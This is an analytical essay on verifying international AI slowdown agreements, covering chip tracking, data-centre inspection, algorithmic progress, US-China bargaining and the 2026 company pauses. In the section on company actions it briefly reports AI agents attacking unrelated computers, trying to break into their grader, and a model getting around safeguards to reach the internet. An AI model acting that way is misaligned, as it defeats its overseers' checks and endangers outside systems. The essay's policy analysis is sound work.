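Plan S, for "shutdown", has no rising ceiling. Governments track existing chips, verify that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. With compute freed from training, people can use existing models about twice as much. Plan S is close to MIRI's draft. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project considers Plan S simpler and harder for inexpert regulators to botch, but expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would also have made less progress by then, because they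 would have had only older models to study.

### Understanding the rules and predicting their effects

A negotiator with no technical training can understand most of what the proposed agreements require. For example, a training run of 4×10²⁴ FLOP exceeds MIRI's limit, but one of 4×10²³ does not. An adviser can explain in a minute what an H100-equivalent is, and lawyers can argue over the definition as they would over that of a missile launcher. Plan A's declarations and inspections are no harder to understand.

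Its capability ceiling would be harder to apply. Regulators would have to judge how capable a new model was and whether developers could keep it under control, and the two governments might reach different conclusions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that it contains only half a deal, with detailed plans for making compute visible but no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because if American regulators think it is safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese regulators don't, both sides could have perfect information about every chip and still have no agreed answer.

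Predicting what the rules would do is much harder than understanding them. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, which is why Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds. Plan A needs a longer chain of predictions, and people who agree on its terms can still disagree about where it would lead. One commenter under Zvi's post on the scenario argued that millions of AIs as capable as top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, however closely people watched them. Someone replying for the project said that legal research would be transparent and regulated, while illegal research would be short of compute. The commenter still expected people to lose control.

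The economics are also hard to judge. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. The policy analyst James Pethokoukis, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth, and the project itself describes the figure as uncertain. The inspections don't depend on growth that fast, but it would affect whether governments kept the deal, since they would be dividing the proceeds.

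A halt is easier to evaluate than Plan A because it is meant to leave the world with roughly the AI it already has, while Plan A is meant to produce a world nobody has lived in. Even so, people can evaluate both plans as they do most treaties, by checking the rules and arguing about the consequences. MIRI's staged version of its agreement would help, since governments could see how declarations and limited inspections worked before accepting a ban. A trial like this could not show whether AI at the level of top human experts would stay under control.

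### Seeing what a data centre computes

Inspectors could find large data centres, as the UN brief argues, but they would also have to know what was happening inside. Companies would not want to reveal their users' data or their models to a rival power.

Some of the technology for checking compliance exists. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two examples. With attestation, a chip can prove to outsiders that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates. Confidential computing creates a protected area inside a chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there. But two governments could rely on these methods only if both trusted the chip, and its manufacturer is likely to be in one of their countries.

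*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a way around that problem. Engineers would attach network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. A small, simple computer would turn each copy into a short fingerprint, so the operator could not change the record later. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work in the same building, on machines with no outside connection, and compare the results. If the operator had declared that the chips were answering users' questions when they were training a model, the results should not match. Only information that both sides had agreed to share would leave the building.

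The design works with existing AI chips and can, in principle, use parts already on sale. It still depends on conventional guarding and inspection, because a tap can't record traffic on a cable it isn't connected to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, likewise treats building security, mutual checking of hardware and code, and confidentiality as separate parts of verification, all of which have to work at once.

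Engineers have not got very far in building verification equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips that combines network taps with rerunning computations. The firm is also working on the design of the taps, on using electricity consumption as evidence and on wiping chips' memory. These components are promising, though the account comes from the people building them. A treaty would need the equipment to work on millions of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

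*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a workshop report by nacicankaya, describes another possible difficulty, a conflict between devices that have to read encrypted traffic and the requirements for that traffic in Security Level 5, a standard specialists have proposed to protect AI models from the most capable states. Participants discussed workarounds and were still deciding how to build small demonstrations.

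Tampering is already a practical problem. In written testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited an investigation into smugglers who learned that inspectors were coming to check on servers they had already sent to China. The smugglers copied the serial numbers and stuck them on other machines. An inspector who checked only serial numbers could have certified those machines as the missing ones. Chips that proved their identity cryptographically would make this harder to do. But Scher and colleagues warn that such remote checks are at an early stage, and that an owner whose chips nobody has located could refuse to update the software.

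Beyond monitoring, Plan A would eventually require chips in data centres to carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Engineers would have to make that switch reliable enough to stop a country that cheats and secure enough that a hacker could not use it to shut down the world's AI. Governments would also have to accept that a rival might use it during an unrelated dispute.

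Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting the monitoring technology ready would take one to two years. Alexander discloses that he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from supporters of the plan, and a pilot on one rack is not enough to confirm them. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of the data centres.

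### What could somebody do with a hidden 1%?

Even excellent monitoring cannot cover a data centre that inspectors have not found. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to be able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. In the project's scenario, as Hamamoto points out, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Governments at first cannot trace about 1% of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. They find half of these chips in data centres that analysts identify from satellite images, and offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

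The project has also estimated how much AI compute China could obtain by cheating without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side competently too.

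Smuggling offers a rough check on Alexander's guess that 1.5% of the world's AI compute would remain hidden in 2029. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock, twice Alexander's figure. But owners could still declare smuggled chips, especially if offered an amnesty. The stock is also growing fast. Plan A equates 0.001% of the world's compute in 2029 with about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 280 million. The same 660,000 would be less than 0.25% of that. Smugglers can get large quantities of chips past present controls, so whether 1.5% is a sensible guess for 2029 depends on how much better the controls are by then.

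Satellite images are most useful for monitoring the largest data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the companies' announcements did not always match what the images showed. Imagery can therefore reveal a false declaration about a giant data centre. It is much less useful for finding a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse, and it can't show what a chip is calculating.

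If one side hid 1% of the 2029 stock, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and could make them all work together, they would perform about 10²⁹ FLOP in a year by Epoch's conversion. They would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five minutes.

That would not necessarily end an agreement, because the 10²⁴ limit is deliberately cautious and models well beyond it already exist. A cheat would care more about how its compute compared with that of the leading companies. The reply on behalf of the project under Zvi's post estimated that a covert effort would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. That figure fits the median diversion of 1.5 million chips. With the full 2.8 million, the covert effort would have about a sixteenth, so a training run that took a leading company three months would take the hidden project four years.

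The hidden effort would also need electricity, cooling and staff who kept quiet for years, and it would have difficulty using the best legal AI systems for its research without the monitors noticing. The project estimates a chance of around 10% that such an effort would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50% that the deal will have dissolved or badly decayed by then. If those guesses are anywhere near right, the deal's failure is a bigger worry than the hidden 1%.

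Governments could improve guesses like these before relying on them. For example, each could hide some of its own chips in a practice exercise and see how many the other side's inspectors found.

### Better algorithms and the life of a deal

How long an agreement based on chips can work depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress at that rate.

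If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log *r* years. After that, a model that now requires the compute at MIRI's ban threshold could be trained below the monitoring threshold. A thirtyfold reduction, which takes log 30 ÷ log *r* years, would let the hidden project in Plan A match what the leading companies could train before the deal.

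| Pace of algorithmic progress | Before training at the ban threshold needs no monitoring | Before the hidden project catches up with the pre-deal leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Historical pace (3× a year) | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Half that pace | 8.4 years | 6.2 years |
| One tenth of that pace | 42 years | 31 years |

The table leaves out sudden breakthroughs and assumes that small projects benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones do. Catching up with the pre-deal leaders would not by itself give the hidden project a superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the table shows that any such estimate depends heavily on governments slowing algorithmic progress as well as controlling chips.

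MIRI's draft prohibits algorithmic research. Under Plan A, regulators steer companies towards improving AI with more compute, because algorithms, unlike data centres, can leak to a covert project. They also favour algorithmic advances that are hard to copy or that only work at a very large scale. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, the last column of the table is too pessimistic. But the same commenter called the question an important crux, and a single discovery that works efficiently at small scale could overturn the calculation.

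Another commenter there wanted governments to punish researchers for spreading new knowledge about AI. Governments have restricted publication on radar and nuclear weapons for decades, so such a law is possible. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety claims, though he was open to it if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm.

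A third participant asked what would happen if researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments knew it. Each could then secretly run such a system without much compute, and inspecting large data centres would no longer reassure the other. The commenter who favoured secrecy agreed that this would be very bad news and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay. Secrecy might postpone the point at which chip control stops working, but after that the agreement would depend on each government believing that the system was too dangerous for anyone, itself included, to run.

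### Would Plan A stockpile the means of its own failure?

Researcher Tom Davidson has raised an objection that applies much more to Plan A than to a halt. The plan lets the world keep building data centres while regulators limit what companies may do with them. He calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because governments could use it to race to superintelligence if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, world compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 200 times the 2029 figure. A race that restarted then would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

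Kokotajlo accepts the problem, and told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal breaks down, data centres built after it should be destroyed to bring the world back to roughly where it started. The scenario's mechanism for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly seize them, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips to prevent the other from capturing them.

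People can understand this plan, and it targets machines instead of cities. Its success would depend on what leaders decided in a crisis, with some of the most valuable property on Earth at stake. A government might hesitate, or try to capture the other side's chips before anyone could destroy them. Better engineering could make the destruct mechanism reliable, but someone would still have to decide to use it.

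The simpler remedy is to build fewer chips. A contributor to the scenario, writing under the AI Futures Project's announcement, prefers "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic research continue at whatever pace the remaining chips allow. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave much less compute to fuel rapid AI progress if the deal collapsed, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can police ideas. But it also gives up much of the abundance that is supposed to keep everybody in Plan A's deal.

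MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem because it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might move quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could take a decade or more. They leave the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI.

### How much of the missing piece is engineering?

For data centres that governments already know about, most of the remaining work is engineering. The working paper's design needs no new scientific theory, and its cost is modest on Kokotajlo's figures. Somebody still has to turn a pilot on one rack into equipment that withstands a hostile state, and reconcile it with the security rules that protect AI models. One to two years may be an optimistic estimate, but the work can start before any agreement is signed, since a single government could pay for all of it.

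An agreement's need for this equipment depends on what it permits. Inspectors can verify a complete stop to training with fairly crude methods, because any large training run is a violation. Plan A pauses training in its first year for that reason. Once training restarts, inspectors need the better devices to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. The lack of finished equipment is therefore a weak reason to reject a temporary pause, but a good reason to delay the later stages of Plan A.

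Finding hidden chips is mostly intelligence work. It gets harder with delay, because each year adds chips whose locations nobody recorded, and a government that expects an agreement has time to hide some. Tracking sales from now on would help more than inventing a better device in 2029.

Better engineering would not settle who decides when to raise Plan A's ceiling, and no device can detect when a researcher thinks of a more efficient algorithm. Governments can slow such discoveries by limiting compute, restricting research or both. If they do neither, an agreement based on chips would weaken badly within a few years, even if every tap and seal worked perfectly.

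## Why have governments and companies not agreed to slow down?

Governments could start building inspection equipment now, but few will pay for much of it until they want an agreement that requires inspection. By early December 2026, no government had agreed to slow AI development, although the heads of the leading American AI companies had said publicly that it should slow.

War poses a similar puzzle, which the political scientist James Fearon describes in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Wars destroy things both sides want, so there should nearly always be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction. Fearon gives two main reasons why they fail to reach such a bargain. First, each government has private information about its own strength and resolve,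 and a motive to misrepresent both. Second, governments face commitment problems, in which one offers terms that everyone knows it will have a reason to break later, for instance once it has become stronger.

Both reasons carry over to AI. A government can't easily prove that it has no secret training run, and no president can promise what the next one will do. But Fearon takes for granted that governments know war is costly. Plenty of policymakers have never thought of the AI race as dangerous, and others expect the winner to gain more than any bargain could offer. That makes four obstacles:

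- Leaders may not believe in the danger.
- They may believe in it and still expect to gain more by racing.
- They may be ready to hold back but distrust the other side.
- They may trust the other side's present leaders but have no way to bind whoever comes next, in either country.

### A race between two governments

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to restrain themselves. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, in made-up units.

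| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This government restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| This government races | 4 | 1 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 instead of 0. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down.

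Suppose the government comes to believe that a superintelligence built in a hurry could kill its own citizens too, and lowers the value it assigns to racing alone from 4 to 2. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds 50%. The government would presumably also assign a lower value to both sides racing. If it lowered that value from 1 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

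Inspections can work without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Suppose the prize is still 4, and inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheater early enough for the rival to start racing again, which leaves the cheater with 1. If the rival is keeping the deal, complying is worth 3 and cheating is worth an average of *d* + 4(1 − *d*), or 4 − 3*d*. Cheating therefore has no advantage if *d* is at least one third.

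Most governments are unsure whether the danger is real. If a government assigns probability *q* to the danger being real, its expected payoff from racing alone is 4 − 2*q*. Without inspections, restraint is then worthwhile only if *p* × *q* is at least one half.

| Belief that the danger is real (*q*) | Trust needed without inspections (*p*) | Detection needed if the rival is complying (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
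| 0% | No amount is enough | 33% |
| 25% | No amount is enough | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | None |
| 75% | 67% | None |
| 100% | 50% | None |

Stronger belief in the danger and better inspections can each help governments agree to slow down, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. A government that puts the chance of danger at 25% will never slow down on trust alone, but it will keep an agreement if inspections catch one in five violations. Even a government that is certain of the danger needs some reason to expect its rival to comply, and inspections can provide one.

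The more a government expects to gain from racing alone, the more reliably inspectors have to catch cheating to deter it. If the government values racing alone at 10 instead of 4 and doesn't believe in the danger, inspectors have to catch 78% of cheats. The people who make these decisions sometimes talk as if the gain were that large.

### How many policymakers believe in the danger?

The fullest evidence on what policymakers believe about AI risk comes from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author meets policymakers for a living. He sorts them into four levels. Those at Level 0 know that serious people think there is a big problem, and those at Level 1 are convinced that AI could threaten human existence. Those at Level 2 actively push for safety, and those at Level 3 do so even when they lose something by it or become isolated.

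He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached even Level 0. The US Congress is somewhat further along. Forty current members, about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He places those discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3.

He adds that the forty are up from a handful in early 2023 and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Growing from five members to forty takes three doublings, or less than a year and a half at that pace, so either most of the growth is recent or the pace is slower than he says. A count of public statements also misses members who worry in private and includes some who mention the subject without being worried.

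CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, but only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". Fewer than 1% explicitly named existential risk. The search looked for exact words, and the head of CeSIA later acknowledged a reader's finding that about 7% raised loss-of-control concerns. He then read some of these and found only about ten that mentioned extinction, disempowerment or anything comparable. The low figure therefore still holds, but it covers organisations that answer UN consultations and is little direct evidence of what presidents and ministers think.

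He notes that in 2023 senior officials at the European Commission held 84 meetings about AI with industry and 12 with civil society. He is an advocate, but these counts are easy enough to check. His explanation of policymakers' attitudes is much less certain. He thinks most of the world's most influential policymakers are unworried mainly because they have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

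Some policymakers have already discussed very powerful AI and were unimpressed. The American policy analyst Dean Ball reported after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that talking about it slightly discredits the speaker in global policy circles, because people see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. More meetings might help change that view if someone other than an American company asks for them, but they would do less to sway a leader who understands the argument for slowing down and has other priorities.

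### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12, the head of Anthropic took up the same cause in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

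He had also been alarmed by an incident at OpenAI. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, recounts how a group of the company's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a slightly more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

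1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, under a waiver from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and going as far as a full pause.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsements were fairly vague. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

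On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI.

Individual companies went further. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on November 30 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later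 models more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

The delay is real and lasts at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees following. Smaller research projects continued. But neither pause is coordination, because neither company held back on the understanding that the other would. Each accepted a competitive disadvantage and hoped the others would not exploit it too much.

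A joint pause among the companies might be illegal, because competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid this problem and protect careful companies from careless ones. Amodei now asks Congress for a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help improve its successors.

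Outsiders have reasons to distrust Anthropic's request for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set. A slowdown could preserve its lead and save it money, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last. The head of Nvidia, who opposes a slowdown, also has a financial interest, because companies would buy fewer of its chips. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators, because companies usually do that slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is loud and public.

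I find it hard to say how much of this is self-interest, and a proposal can be sound even if it profits the person who makes it. But suspicion of self-interest makes it harder for the proposer to convince a government. Trump responded by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

The companies have also been ambiguous about the danger. In November Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. A president who accepted Amodei's reassurance could reasonably conclude that competent companies don't need a treaty.

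### What the two governments did

Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay and refused a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Both remarks are about the importance of winning, so better inspections alone would probably not have changed either man's mind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance.

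Two weeks later the same governments agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

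Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which said Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the United States would still restrict sales of advanced chips to China. On the same trip, Trump called AI "almost completely good", said people had to watch it carefully, and opposed any international rule that would stifle it.

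Nothing in this record slows development. The incident line is still useful because it lets each government tell the other that something was an accident. Otherwise that information would stay private, and a rival might assume the worst. Warnings from inside the industry have also begun to reach legislators. After Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November that people should not accept handing society over to AI, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

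Chatham House traces the deadlock to structural differences between the United States and China. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees little reason to accept limits from abroad. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. China's position is easier to change by technical means, since engineers are working on inspections that wouldn't reveal this information, but such inspections would give the United States no new reason to want a treaty.

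### An easy problem, or no bargain at all?

In April 2026, Grace challenged four company heads, Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to arrange a pause. She said the group included a world champion at the board game Diplomacy and suggested that they weren't trying as hard as they could. Five months later, all four supported slower development.

This was about as good a test of her argument as anyone could have hoped for. The quick initial agreement supported her, since people who had feuded for years agreed in less than a day, which suggests they weren't caught in an irresistible arms race. Then the effort stalled at the president, and by December the companies had made separate delays but had not agreed to a mutual pause. Her defenders can fairly reply that her question assumed the four had decided on a joint pause, when in fact they had only endorsed "pacing". She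 had also asked whether they could get cooperation from the other people they needed. The events of the autumn suggest that the American president was one of those people and that he was harder to persuade than she implied.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman criticises Plan A for treating a shared interest as if it were an agreement. He thinks the main obstacle is settling the terms, more than a lack of effort. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits on capability, and who inspects facilities with military links.

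Plan A would appeal to China because it would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. The United States would probably reject the deal for the same reasons. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman concludes that verification can't help when no division of the benefits is acceptable to both sides.

He also objects to the idea that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand superintelligence. They might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international consortium that inspects their research and constrains their military. If he is right, some of what the CeSIA essay would count as ignorance is a different judgement about national interests.

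His other complaint is that Plan A requires China and the United States to acquire each other's strengths within about three years. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly but is badly suited to independent audits, while the United States is better at audits and much worse at directing private companies. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all matter to the chip supply, would also want concessions of their own.

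These objections seem strong to me against Plan A as a forecast, but its authors' individual estimates of its chance of happening range from only 3 to 15%. Friedman is less convincing if he means that no acceptable bargain exists, because he shows only that two obvious ones fail. In Fearon's account, a bargain exists whenever the losses from conflict are large enough that avoiding them leaves something to share. A government that came to expect a 20% chance of losing everything in a race might accept terms that it would reject today. Leaders' disbelief in the danger may therefore partly explain why there seems to be no acceptable bargain, but nobody can tell how much it explains until they believe in the danger.

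Friedman does think cooperation is possible. He favours narrow measures such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangerous capabilities, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons, with easier access to chips as a possible reward. The steps Washington and Beijing took in the autumn look much closer to his list than to Plan A.

### The argument for staying ahead

The strongest case against slowing down starts from the danger of losing to China. Anthropic published a paper on that competition, *2028*, in May 2026, four months before Amodei, its CEO, called for a slower pace. *2028* urges the United States to tighten its controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models through fake accounts. It argues that these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

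The first reason is political. The Chinese government already uses AI for surveillance and censorship, and more powerful systems could let it repress people without relying on human enforcers, who are expensive and sometimes refuse. The second is about safety. If Chinese companies are only a few months behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

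Anthropic supports talks with China but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. It has an obvious commercial interest in this policy, since it competes with the companies that would lose their chips, but the argument still has force. A country with an 18-month lead can hold back for most of that time without getting the payoff of 0 for restraining alone, which a country with a two-month lead can't do.

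But the argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety, and that its rival wouldn't react. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would respond if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. Fearon's commitment problem suggests that the response could be hostile. A country that expects to be dominant in two years can't credibly promise today that it won't exploit its position, so its rival has a reason to act before then, by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or worse.

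A New Indian Express column finds the same tension in Amodei's September essay, which asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. This result concerns only the laggard's choices in the model. In practice, a laggard with few chips advances slowly even when it sprints, which is most of what Anthropic hopes for.

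### Promises that outlast the people who make them

Even if the present leaders of both countries believed in the danger, gave up hope of winning and accepted inspections, they would still have to worry that their successors could abandon an agreement. Chatham House lists American withdrawals from climate agreements and the World Health Organization, which any Chinese negotiator would remember. In the United States, a treaty needs the Senate's consent, and courts could overturn measures against privately owned data centres. A spoken understanding like the one in Shenzhen binds a future president even less than a treaty would.

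Companies have the same difficulty, as their abandoned promises to pause showed. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, because it listed its shares eleven days before announcing its latest delay. Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay, since the shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though the company also joined a major stock index that day. They might object to a delay of six months. Amodei says that only a law could make everyone comply.

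A deal can be better than a race even if it has a large chance of collapsing later. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A collapsing within ten years at about 48%. With the payoffs from the two-government race, each side gets 3 if the deal holds and 1 if both race. If a collapse leaves a government that kept its word with 0, the deal is worth 0.52 × 3, or 1.56, which is still more than 1. If inspectors give enough warning for that government to rejoin the race on equal terms, the deal is worth about 2.

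A government that expects to win the race might value the mutual race at 2.5, in which case it should refuse both versions of the deal. It is therefore much easier to persuade the side that thinks it is behind to accept a shaky agreement, and in 2026 the United States did not think it was behind.

The obvious remedy is to make agreements hard to leave, but Dean Ball fears that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules. He thinks the American government is incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. The head of CeSIA, who says Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously, replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, waiting would do far more harm than a flawed law. That follows if the chance is anywhere near that high, but Ball's caution makes sense given his far lower estimate.

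Congress has already faced a small version of this problem, because a weak first federal AI law that overrides stricter state laws could block better ones for years. In October somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had promoted, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise how the bill treated state laws. In November Amodei argued that federal rules should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas.

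If an agreement is designed so that a reckless future government can't abandon it, a sensible one would also struggle to fix its flaws. Friedman suggests starting with limited inspections and reversible concessions, and requiring governments to give notice before they withdraw. That would leave room to correct mistakes and give the other side some months to prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast a country can resume the race after a pause.

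## What could AI do for negotiation, and could the parties check it?

Dave Friedman thinks the main obstacle to Plan A is finding terms that the United States and China would both accept. If he is right, better bargaining might help even before the two governments trust each other more. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests that automated negotiation could help AI companies and governments find alternatives to racing. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) gives outline designs.

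### Finding deals that people miss

Negotiators often miss the best available deal because they are short of time, there are many parties, or the parties can't share information openly. Forethought thinks AI could ease all three problems.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over inspections and access to chips. The first values getting its way on inspections at 8 points and on chips at 2, while the second has the opposite priorities. Each gets 5 points if they split both issues evenly, and 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about.

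With two issues, any competent diplomat would spot this exchange. With ten issues and four options for each, there are about a million possible packages, and with twenty issues there are about a trillion. Negotiators settle issues one at a time or amend a first draft, so they never consider most of the packages. An AI that knew what each side wanted could compare a great many of them.

The design in Forethought's sketches works roughly like this:

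1. Each government has an AI delegate, which reads the background documents and questions officials until it has a model of what they want.
2. The delegates communicate through a separate AI mediator, which a trusted third party runs.
3. The mediator looks for packages that every party would think well of, and proposes them.
4. Each delegate brings the proposal back to its government, with an explanation of the trade-offs and of how hard it would be to get more.

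The benefit should grow with the number of parties. Plan A would have six parties if it included the four other governments that matter to the chip supply. Six parties can form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, any of which might prefer a separate deal. Forethought suggests that AI could work out what each possible coalition would think of each possible agreement. It also describes a facilitator for larger meetings that interviews 3 to 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and redrafts its proposal as they object.

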